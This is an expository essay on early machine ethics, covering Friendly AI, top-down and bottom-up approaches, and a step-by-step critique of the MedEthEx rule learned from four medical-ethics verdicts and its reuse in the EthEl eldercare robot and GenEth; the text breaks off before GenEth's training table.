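# Learning ethics from worked examples and expert judgments in early machine ethics

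## Machine ethics and Friendly AI in the early 2000s

Machine ethics, the academic field that tries to make machines behave ethically, took shape between about 2000 and 2006 among a small number of philosophers and computer scientists. The older field of computer ethics dealt with what people do with computers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguished machine ethics by its focus on the behavior of the machines. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, was founded in 2000 around the ideas of the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the same years, it was planning for an AI that would rewrite its own design until it far surpassed human intelligence, and it wanted that AI to be benevolent.

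These groups had very different machines in mind, but they all faced the problem that nobody can write down the rules of right and wrong in full. A machine that meets situations its builders never foresaw therefore needs some other source of guidance. An obvious approach is to teach it the way parents teach children, by showing it cases, telling it which answers are right, and hoping it learns what the right answers have in common.

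Moral behavior is hard to specify with rules. The best-known attempt is Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, then require obedience, then self-preservation, with each law yielding to those before it. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor pointed out that a robot that took the first law literally might have to leave its owner and travel the world preventing harm to strangers, or obstruct its owner's plans because nearly every plan carries some risk. More modest rules fail too. In an interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, gave the example of "Never borrow a tool without asking", which is wrong when an emergency makes borrowing the tool the decent thing to do. Allen and colleagues wrote that engineers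 build good systems for well-specified tasks, but that there is "no clear task specification for moral behavior".

Moor thought this less damaging than it looks. He argued that even if no algorithm tells an agent exactly what to do in every situation, people still manage to act ethically, so they must use some other procedure, and nothing obvious stops a robot from using a similar one. The argument is fair, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should build. One proposal was to teach machines by example.

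### The academic field

The term "machine ethics" is older than the field. An encyclopedia article, *Machine ethics*, traces it to Mitchell Waldrop, who called for a theory and practice of machine ethics in the spirit of Asimov's laws in *AI Magazine* in 1987. In the 1990s, the computer scientist James Gips dismissed those laws as "laws for slaves" in *Towards the Ethical Robot* and asked how one might program a robot to behave more like an ethical person.

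Later authors kept returning to "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. An AI journal had invited Allen to write an article, and he found the question of how to make a machine behave ethically on a list of topics where philosophers could help AI. Allen was not an ethicist, so he brought in Varner, who was. By Allen's account, he first wanted to know whether a program could compute the theories of Immanuel Kant or Jeremy Bentham. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, credits the 2000 paper with the phrase "artificial moral agent", meaning a machine able to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do.

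The paper also proposed a way to tell whether such a machine had succeeded. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell them apart. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a moral version without conversation. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a person and one by a machine, with every identifying detail removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. They noted that people often behave badly, so a machine indistinguishable from them might still fall short of what anyone would want from it.

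Machine ethics got its own meeting in autumn 2005, when Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, organised a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The published contents list (AAAI, 2005) has nineteen papers on varied topics. Some are about whether a robot could have any moral or legal standing. One describes a household robot that would follow utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Others propose Kantian machines, proofs in deontic logic (the formal logic of obligation and permission), or a statistical store of moral common sense, or draw lessons from two programs that reason about ethical cases.

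Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the reviewers had rejected, criticised the selection in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He complained that every paper on implementation relied on logic except Marcello Guarini's, which trained a neural network, and he thought the organisers should have included reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. His description is too sweeping, since at least the statistical proposal does not fit it, but he was right that learning from examples was one of several approaches and not the dominant one.

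Several of the same people then wrote for the July/August 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, where *Why Machine Ethics?* appeared. Allen and colleagues used ordinary machines as examples: driverless trains, hospital couriers, robot vacuum cleaners, and a credit card company's computer that refused Allen's card at a petrol pump because he had driven from Texas to California without using it along the way. That refusal mattered little, but they asked how the reader would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

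The first realistic use was in medicine, where Wallach expected early systems to be advisers that point out considerations a doctor might have missed. He worried that an adviser could become the real decision-maker without anyone having chosen that, because a doctor who overruled it would leave a computerised record that a lawyer could later find. Susan Anderson nonetheless preferred to begin with advisers, for a more philosophical reason. An adviser on how people should treat one another need not settle whether a machine's own interests count in the calculation, as a machine that acts for itself must.

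Care robots were the other favourite example. In their later anthology *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a small robot that can only set and give reminders. The robot asks an elderly woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking her pills. A relative watches over the internet, and the video gives no sign that the woman knows. When she has visitors and sends the robot away, it replies "You don't love me anymore". Nobody had set out to build a machine with moral responsibilities, but within a few minutes its behaviour had raised questions of autonomy, privacy and deception. A cash machine has so few possible actions that its designers can anticipate them all and build in safeguards, but the designers of a care robot cannot do this.

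### Seed AI and Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute started from a hypothetical machine that Yudkowsky called a seed AI, which begins below human level and is built to understand and improve its own design. Progress is expected to be rapid because each improvement makes the AI somewhat better at finding others, so the next one may come sooner or go further. If the returns from each improvement stay high enough, the AI surpasses its programmers and continues, perhaps very quickly, to an intelligence far beyond any person's. Whether they would stay high enough is an empirical question, and in 2001 there was no seed AI on which to test it.

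Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for the kind of AI he wanted this process to produce. His short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The capital F marks a technical term unrelated to friendliness of manner. Six weeks later, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the full treatment in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document on how to design a benevolent goal system and how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. The Alignment Forum's later summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, notes that the book is about the architecture of such goal systems and mostly leaves their content aside. Yudkowsky wanted a structure rather than a better list of laws. It would let an AI acquire good goals, partly from its programmers' examples and corrections, and keep them while everything else about it changed.

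The academics mostly declined to think about such machines. Allen and colleagues wrote that they were not futurists and did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real. Allen later called himself "a bit more pessimistic" than those who predicted a rapid take-off within 25 to 30 years, but he also said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren did not live among robots able to do anything a person can. The two sides disagreed more about timing and speed than about what is possible.

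A teacher who expects to be able to correct mistakes later can risk making some. Moor took this for granted: if an ethical robot malfunctioned, people could repair it so that it acted better in future. Wallach cited a similar reassurance from the roboticist Jordan Pollack, who held that AI needs so much infrastructure that people could stop a dangerous line of machines by interfering with the supply chain. Anyone who expects a seed AI to outgrow its programmers cannot rely on either argument, because the lessons must be right, or at least correctable, before that happens. Wallach came close to this view in one passage, where he wrote that advanced systems would need something like a virtuous character, built into the whole design, which the system "neither can nor would consider dismantling", but he did not explain how to build one.

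### Top-down and bottom-up

Allen and his co-authors sorted the possible methods into "top-down" and "bottom-up" approaches, terms that remained in use. A top-down approach starts from a stated ethical theory or rule and builds the machine to follow it. A bottom-up approach lets moral behaviour emerge through learning or evolution, without a prior theory of what that behaviour should be.

Bentham's utilitarianism gives a simple top-down example. For each action open to it, the program lists the people affected. For each person it multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability, then adds up the results:

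total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The program chooses the action with the highest total. For example, a care robot might have to decide whether to wake a sleeping man for his pill, scoring intensity from −2 to 2 and measuring duration in days. Waking him is certain to annoy him mildly for a tenth of a day, which gives −1 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.1. Letting him sleep carries a 5 per cent chance of three miserable days, which gives −2 × 3 × 0.05 = −0.3, so the robot wakes him. Anyone can inspect this reasoning, which Allen considered the great strength of top-down methods. The weakness is in the inputs, because actions have endless consequences and a program that tried to gather all of them would fall into what he and Wallach called a "computational black hole".

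As examples of the bottom-up approach, Wallach cited the philosopher Peter Danielson and others who simulated evolution among artificial creatures. The agents interact, the more successful ones leave more descendants, copying introduces small variations, and the researcher watches whether something like cooperation spreads without being programmed in. But evolution needs a measure of success, and it is far from clear what that should be for a moral agent. Learning is also slow, and Allen added that it is often hard to tell why a complex system of this kind did what it did.

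Learning from judged cases belongs mainly to the bottom-up family, and the learner succeeds when it agrees with the people who judged the cases. That raises the question of what their verdicts express. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) connect the older terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" with more recent work on giving AI systems human values. They observe that "values" can mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles they could reasonably defend, and that we come to know the two in different ways.

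### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

A method can also take part of its structure from a theory and learn the rest. The theory most clearly suited to this was that of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross rejected the idea that all morality follows from one principle. He listed several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs one has done, to return favours, to be just, to help others, to improve oneself and to avoid doing harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand.

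If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and on the way come across an accident whose victims you could help, you should stop and help them. The promise still has force, which is why you owe your friend an explanation afterwards, but helping the victims matters more. Allen and colleagues noticed that engineers already had an equivalent for this kind of duty in the distinction between hard constraints, which a program must never violate, and soft constraints, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals.

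Ross gave no general procedure for deciding which duty is weightier. He thought that a person has to judge each case on its particulars. That may well be true of people, but a program needs a computable way to settle conflicts between duties, which a list of duties alone does not provide. Susan Anderson proposed, as Anderson and Anderson report, that a machine could learn the missing decision principle "by generalizing from intuitions about correct answers in particular cases". She tried this out with Michael Anderson and Chris Armen in MedEthEx, an adviser on medical ethics.

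The proposal depends on Anderson and Anderson's claim that ethicists agree about what to do in many particular dilemmas, even though they have argued over general principles for centuries without settling them. Allen similarly said that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. If they are right, verdicts are easier to obtain than rules, so it makes sense to collect verdicts and have a machine look for the rules behind them.

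### Learning from labelled examples

A training case consists of a described situation and a verdict, called the label, that the learner is to reproduce. Given a set of such cases, a learning program searches for a rule, or adjusts a set of numbers that serves as one, until its answers match the labels. A program could match every label just by storing the cases in a table, so the aim is generalisation, which means giving correct answers on cases outside the training set. Researchers usually check for this by holding back some judged cases during training and testing the program on them afterwards.

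A hypothetical care robot illustrates the difficulty. It must learn when to remind a patient again about medication the patient has declined. Each case has two features: whether missing the dose would be dangerous, and whether the patient understands the risk. An ethicist judges three cases. In the first two, missing the dose would not be dangerous, and the ethicist says the robot should leave the patient alone, whether or not the patient understands the risk. In the third, missing the dose would be dangerous and the patient does not understand the risk, and the ethicist says the robot should repeat the reminder.

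At least two rules fit these verdicts. One is to repeat the reminder whenever missing the dose is dangerous. The other is to repeat it only when missing the dose is dangerous and the person does not understand the risk. The rules differ only in a case the ethicist never judged, where a woman understands the danger of skipping her pill and has decided to skip it. The three cases support both rules equally, so the choice depends on whatever preference the programmers have built into the learner. Many learning programs choose the shorter rule when both fit. A program that did so here would get all its training cases right, but it would go on reminding a competent adult about a decision she has already made, much like the robot with the pillbox.

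## MedEthEx: a rule learned from four verdicts

MedEthEx advises on a single kind of medical dilemma, using a rule that a learning program derived from four judged cases. Its designers showed an early version at a 2005 symposium on AI in elder care. Anderson, Anderson and Armen explained how it works in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). In a companion paper, *MedEthEx* (2006), they called it a first step towards machines that could deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way. The system is small enough that a reader can follow every step by hand, including the learning.

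### Why the team gave up on Jeremy

The team had begun with utilitarianism. Their program Jeremy uses a simplified version of Bentham's calculation that leaves out duration. For each person an action would affect, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three likelihoods, which the program counts as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The team thought a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and consider every option.

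They dropped Jeremy because it was based on utilitarianism. They held that a good theory of right action should never imply that the same act is both right and wrong, and that it should give an answer in every dilemma, be usable in practice, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Utilitarianism can meet the first three requirements, but most ethicists believe it fails the last.

Suppose that killing one person would save five. If the user enters death as very displeasurable, survival as very pleasurable and both as very likely, each survival adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to an action's score and each death subtracts 1.6. Killing scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4 and refraining scores −6.4, so Jeremy recommends killing.

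Ross's theory does better here, because it treats avoiding harm and doing good as separate duties and gives more weight to avoiding harm. But the authors pointed out that it has no procedure for settling conflicts between duties, so it can fail all four of their tests. For instance, one duty can make an action right while another makes it wrong. They also worried that people could excuse whatever they felt like doing by claiming that the duty in its favor was the strongest.

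They turned to the philosopher John Rawls for the missing procedure. In 1951 he had proposed a way of arriving at moral principles, which he later named reflective equilibrium. The Andersons summarise it in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and repeating until principle and intuition agree. Anderson and colleagues made this into a training method. They looked for dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer, had a program extract a principle, and planned to revise the principle wherever it went wrong on new cases.

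In reflective equilibrium as philosophers usually understand it, a person may revise a principle to fit judgments about cases, but may also give up a judgment because a well-supported principle goes against it. MedEthEx revises only the principle. It has no way to flag for an ethicist a verdict that looks odd beside the others.

### One dilemma, three duties

The team took their duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which has four: to help the patient (beneficence), to avoid harm (nonmaleficence), to be just, and to respect the patient's autonomy. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) notes that the framework does not prescribe a unique answer when these principles conflict. Ross's theory has the same gap, but it has seven duties rather than four. Susan Anderson knew medical ethics, and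 the team believed that medical ethicists agree with one another more than other applied ethicists do.

In this common dilemma, a healthcare worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, who has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment. Justice is not at issue, which leaves three duties to consider.

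Much depends on whether a patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous. For it to be, the patient must understand their condition and what will probably happen without treatment. They must also be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

Each action receives a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm the worker could have prevented. Beneficence is scored the same way for the patient's quality of life. Autonomy takes only three values here: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one.

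If trying again would prevent some harm (+1), accepting the refusal lets that harm happen (−1), so the two actions have opposite values for nonmaleficence, and likewise for beneficence. Three facts therefore define a case: how much harm is at stake (none, some or severe), how much quality of life could improve (none, some or a lot), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

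### The four verdicts

The authors took their verdicts from a book by the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team. They trained the program on four of the 18 cases.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The worker should accept his decision, since it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body. In another, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the worker should accept it too.

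In the other two cases the worker should try again. In one, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he has no cancer. In the other, a man with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery. Years of rejection have left him resigned to being an outcast. His doctor believes that depression is causing him to refuse and that the operation could transform his life.

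The table lists the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's, so a positive number means that the duty favours the better action, and a negative number means that it favours the worse one.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
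| 2. Virus | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4. Facial surgery | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

Anderson and colleagues rejected giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weighted scores. They thought linear weights could not express the relations between the duties, and they did not want to assume in advance what those relations were. The four verdicts support their decision, because no set of positive fixed weights can reproduce them. In the antibiotic case, 3 points of autonomy outweigh 4 points of nonmaleficence and 4 of beneficence together. In the chemotherapy case, 2 points of nonmaleficence and 2 of beneficence together outweigh 2 points of autonomy. With fixed weights, doubling the scores would not change that result, so 4 points of nonmaleficence and 4 of beneficence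 would outweigh 4 points of autonomy. The two verdicts would therefore require 3 points of autonomy to outweigh 4.

### How the program learns its clauses

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples. It learns the relation *supersedes(Action1, Action2)*, which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. Each training case provides a positive example, and swapping its two actions provides a negative one, because if accepting supersedes trying again in the antibiotic case, trying again must not supersede accepting. The four negative examples are the table's differences with the signs reversed: (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2).

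The learner starts from the most general hypothesis possible, that every action supersedes every other. This covers all the positive examples but all the negative ones as well, so the learner adds conditions until the negative ones drop out. It ended with four clauses, each of which sets a minimum for the three differences:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
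| 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | Antibiotic |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | Virus |
| 3 | ≥ 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 | Chemotherapy |
| 4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | Facial surgery |

An action supersedes another if the differences between them meet all three minimums of at least one clause. Since no difference can be lower than −4, a minimum of −4 is no condition at all. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), on a later agent that uses principles of the same kind, states the general form. A principle is a set of clauses *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ, and each clause *u*ᵢ contains a lower bound *u*ᵢ(*d*) for every duty *d*. Writing *v*(*a*, *d*) for the score of action *a* on duty *d*, the preference comes to this:

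*a* supersedes *b* if, for some clause *u*ᵢ, *v*(*a*, *d*) − *v*(*b*, *d*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*d*) for every duty *d*

The numbers in the clauses come from the examples. Clause 4 must cover the facial surgery case, (0, 4, −2). Requiring a beneficence difference of at least 3 excludes three of the negative examples, whose differences are 2, −2 and −4. The reversed antibiotic case, (4, 4, −3), still meets this condition, but requiring an autonomy difference of at least −2 excludes it. That rules out every negative example, so the learner sets no condition on nonmaleficence.

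The learner forms the other clauses in the same way, and every minimum above −4 is exactly one point above the score of some negative example it has to exclude. The resulting rule covers as many cases as the evidence allows. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that this makes some of its coverage "somewhat speculative", and that other sets of clauses could have covered the same cases.

### All 18 cases

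In nine of the 18 cases, the refusal is fully autonomous. Accepting it scores 2 on autonomy and trying again scores −1, a difference of 3. Clause 1 requires only this difference, so it decides all nine cases in favour of accepting, however much harm or benefit is at stake.

When the refusal is less than fully autonomous, the difference in favour of accepting is only 2, and harm and benefit begin to matter. The nine cases of this kind come out as follows, with the clauses that apply in brackets:

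| Preventable harm | No improvement at stake | Some improvement | Large improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept (2) | Accept (2) | Try again (4) |
| Some | Try again (3) | Try again (3) | Try again (3, 4) |
| Severe | Try again (3) | Try again (3) | Try again (3, 4) |

Clause 2 settles the two cases with no harm and at most some improvement at stake. Clause 3 settles the six in which trying again would prevent harm. Clause 4 applies to three cases, but clause 3 already covers two of them, so it adds only the facial surgery case from which the program learned it. The clauses never favour both actions in the same case.

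Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or a large loss in quality of life. In the other 11 cases, the worker should accept the refusal.

Anderson and colleagues found this result philosophically interesting, and saw it as a strength of their method that four training cases had produced a principle covering the remaining 14. The principle does give the ethicists' answer in all 14, but most of those cases barely tested it. If accepting the refusal is right in the antibiotic case, where harm and benefit count against accepting as heavily as the scale allows, it must also be right in the eight other cases of fully autonomous refusal, where they count against it less. If the worker should let the man with the virus refuse his drug, the same goes for a patient with nothing to gain from treatment. And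 if the worker should try again with the man who denies his cancer, more harm or more benefit can only strengthen the reason to try again, which settles three further cases.

Twelve of the fourteen unseen verdicts follow from the training verdicts by an inference that Anderson and colleagues call common sense: if an action is right in one case, it is also right in any case that favours it at least as strongly on every duty. Any sensible learner would therefore get these twelve right.

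The other two are cases in which treatment would prevent some or severe harm without otherwise improving the patient's life. For example, a false rumour might lead a woman to refuse a vaccine that would protect her but not make her feel any better. The chemotherapy case involved both harm and a loss of benefit, so the training verdicts don't settle whether harm is enough by itself or the patient must also stand to gain something. The learner is designed to favour constraining as few duties as possible, so it selected the rule without the extra condition. That happened to give the answer the ethicists wanted, but the same kind of preference would have led the hypothetical care robot to keep reminding a competent woman to take her pill.

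### How much the scores decide

The learner receives only triples of numbers. To produce them, somebody must first decide how bad the harm would be, how much the patient's life would improve, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

Changing one score by a single point can change the recommendation. Suppose a doctor concludes that the religious belief of the man who refuses the antibiotic is really an irrational fear. Accepting his refusal now scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The difference in favour of trying again becomes (4, 4, −2), clause 3 applies, and MedEthEx recommends trying to change his mind. The only thing that has changed is the judgment about what sort of belief he holds, which is probably the hardest ethical question in the case. MedEthEx takes the answer to that question as an input and does not work it out.

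Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to the Andersons' method mainly because it relies on intuition. They quote the Andersons as saying that they used ethicists' intuitions "to tell us the degree of satisfaction/violation" of each duty as well as the preferable action. The method therefore depends on intuition for both the description of the case and the verdict. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points to the same passage, though it also counts the method among the better attempts to avoid deriving what ought to be done from plain facts.

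The scale even affects which kinds of rule can succeed. Linear weights fail on the four training verdicts partly because a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a doubtful one. If the team had scored it +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.5 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would have reproduced all 18 verdicts. Harm and benefit together could then contribute at most 4 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.75 = 9 in favour of trying again, against 11 for respecting a fully autonomous refusal. For doubtful refusals, trying again would win whenever harm and benefit contributed more than 2, which they do in exactly the seven cases where the ethicists favoured trying again. The need for a richer kind of rule therefore comes partly from the numbers the team chose rather than from the duties themselves.

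Hooker and Kim also object to how the system weighs autonomy. They imagine a company that falsely testifies against a manager and sends her to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain a little, they argue, the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. Yet her autonomy should not be worth more just because more people would profit from violating it.

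The arithmetic objection does not apply to MedEthEx as built, because the program does not add scores across duties. Under clause 1, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case whatever the benefit, and no benefit can score above +2. But the cap creates another problem, because Anderson and colleagues combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one level, an idea they kept from utilitarianism. Somebody has to decide how a small gain to 10,000 people compares on that scale with a large gain to one, and the learner does not help with that decision.

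The authors knew that scoring was difficult, so MedEthEx asks users questions about the case instead of asking for raw numbers. Its interface turns the answers into scores, following paths that the designers built from ethicists' knowledge about each duty. They chose medicine partly because healthcare workers would usually have the information needed to answer. One advantage of this approach is that a doctor may find it easier to say whether a patient understands his illness than whether to press him again, and a colleague can dispute each answer separately. Still, the interface is a second body of ethical instruction, written by hand rather than learned by the program.

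Later systems had the same problem. Coin and Dubljević (2022) discuss an algorithm for clinical ethics by Meier and colleagues, and object that its users must enter several subjective numerical values. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, its designers trained it on 69 complex cases that had come before clinical ethics committees, again using beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. It agreed with ethicists in 92 per cent of its training cases and 75 per cent of its test cases. This is lower than 14 out of 14, but the test was much harder because the cases were real and their answers did not mostly follow from one another.

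### Contradictions outside the 18 cases

The clauses also apply unchanged to actions outside the dilemma. Three duties, each with a difference from −4 to 4, give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible triples, and Anderson and colleagues drew their learned principle as a region in this space. They also planned to test the principle on other dilemmas involving the same duties, and the Andersons later reused it in a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication.

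A doctor might have to choose between two drugs that a patient is equally willing to take. Drug A would prevent some harm but do nothing for the patient's quality of life. Drug B would greatly improve the patient's quality of life but let the harm happen. Their scores for harm prevention, quality of life and autonomy, in that order, are (1, −2, 2) for A and (−1, 2, 2) for B.

The difference in favour of A is (2, −4, 0). Clause 3 requires at least 1 on nonmaleficence and at least −2 on autonomy, and sets no condition on beneficence. The difference meets both minimums, so A supersedes B.

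The difference in favour of B is (−2, 4, 0). Clause 4 requires at least 3 on beneficence and at least −2 on autonomy, and sets no condition on nonmaleficence. The difference meets these minimums too, so B supersedes A.

The principle makes each drug preferable to the other, so a program that stopped at the first success would recommend whichever drug it tested first. The authors had found the same fault with Ross's unaided duties, which can make the same action both right and wrong. The problem arises for 151 of the 729 possible differences, about one in five, which satisfy the principle in both directions. They include (0, 0, 0), because under clause 2 two actions with identical scores each supersede the other.

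The authors said they used logical clauses partly because a program can automatically check whether a principle in that form is consistent across all cases. Such a check over the whole space of cases would have found these contradictions. But during training, inductive logic programming requires a weaker kind of consistency, which is only that the clauses cover none of the negative examples supplied. The learned principle meets that requirement.

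The problem arises because, in all 18 cases, trying again is at least as good as accepting on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and only autonomy ever counts against it. No training case could show how to weigh harm against benefit, so the learner left beneficence out of clause 3 and nonmaleficence out of clause 4. This also weakens the paper's conclusion that the principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence weigh more than violations of beneficence. The principle does treat the two differently, since any preventable harm justifies a second attempt, but a loss of benefit must be large to do so. But when a doctor must choose between avoiding a harm and providing a benefit, as with the two drugs, the principle can support both options.

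Anderson and colleagues' answer to this kind of criticism is that the principle is provisional. The learner treats the unexplored space inside a clause as safe until contrary evidence arrives, and the training program modifies a clause when a new verdict contradicts it. The researchers saw this as faithful to Rawls, whose method also lets new cases change old principles. The Andersons also allowed the case descriptions to change. If two cases have the same scores but deserve different verdicts, the designers can add a duty or a finer grade of satisfaction.

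The two drugs show how the rule could be repaired. Suppose ethicists agree that the doctor should choose A and avoid the harm. The difference in favour of B, (−2, 4, 0), then becomes a negative example, and clause 4 must exclude it. Raising the minimum for beneficence or autonomy enough to do this would also exclude the facial surgery case, so the learner has to set a minimum for nonmaleficence. If it again stops one point above the negative example, the new minimum is −1. The revised clause still gives the right answer in all 18 original cases, and the number of contradictory differences falls from 151 to 91.

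That is a lot to learn from one verdict, and a program could find the next contradiction without any ethical knowledge, but it could not resolve it. Each repair needs another case on which ethicists agree, and Anderson and colleagues accepted that their system could learn a principle only as far as ethicists agree.

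## Ethicists as the standard of correctness

MedEthEx only gives advice, and a healthcare worker who thinks the advice is wrong can ignore it. The Andersons next used its learned principle in EthEl, the Ethical Eldercare System, which acts by itself. EthEl reminds patients to take their medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor. In Philosophy Now, they treated reporting a refusal as the counterpart of trying again in the earlier dilemma, so they used the same principle for both.

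### A robot that reminds and reports

Anderson and Anderson then programmed the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how Nao finds the patient, brings the medication, talks to the patient and emails the doctor when necessary. To their knowledge, no earlier robot had relied on an ethical principle to determine its actions. The learning happened while they were designing the software, so Nao applies the principle but does not revise it.

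A doctor tells the robot when the patient should take the medication. The doctor also enters the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur and for that good to be lost. From this the robot calculates how far each option satisfies or violates three duties over time: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. It issues a reminder once the principle favours reminding over waiting. It emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

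Suppose that harm builds up evenly and reaches the maximum score of 2 eight hours after a missed dose. After *t* hours, telling the doctor scores *t*/4 on preventing harm and keeping quiet scores −*t*/4, a difference of *t*/2. Suppose also that autonomy counts against telling the doctor by 2 points, as it does for a doubtful refusal in MedEthEx. Clause 3 of the MedEthEx principle requires a difference in harm of at least 1, so the robot would email the doctor after about two hours. If the greatest possible harm were only 1, it would wait about four hours. If the pill prevents no harm but brings a large benefit, clause 4 applies. It requires a difference of 3, which takes about six hours to reach. If the benefit is small, the robot never reports the refusal.

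The doctor enters nothing about why the patient refuses. Under the MedEthEx principle, a worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous. The version in *Robot Be Good* lacks this condition and has the robot challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, so their robot would report a woman who understands the risk of skipping her pill and decides to skip it. Reporting her may be defensible, because the doctor can ask her why.

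Nao could choose among only a few actions. The Andersons imagined a fuller version of EthEl that would charge its battery, visit residents, fetch a nurse for someone in distress and deliver reminders. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain that whenever such a robot has to decide, it would update the scores of all its possible actions, rank them by the principle and take one of the highest-ranked. Because the principle selects the best action rather than only vetoing bad ones, it may lead the robot to help someone as well as to refrain from harm. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later reported implementing the approach in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

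### GenEth

MedEthEx and EthEl started from three duties and a fixed scale that the team had chosen in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that starts with neither and builds both through dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, says how strongly each action has them, and says which action is preferable. If a feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. If a feature is absent from the better action or present in the worse one, GenEth infers a duty to minimise it.

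The program also checks for contradictions. Suppose two drivers are speeding by the same amount, and an ethicist says that an automated system should take control from one of them but not from the other, who is taking a passenger to hospital. If the only features so far are the driver's autonomy and the speed limit, the program represents the two cases identically. Either one of the verdicts is wrong or the cases differ in some further way, which the ethicist has to identify. Here the difference is the danger to the passenger, which becomes a new feature with its own duty. Sometimes a finer scale for an existing feature is enough to resolve the contradiction.

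The Andersons' main example is about when a car should take over from its driver. The table lists their six training cases and, for each duty, the better action's score minus the worse action's.

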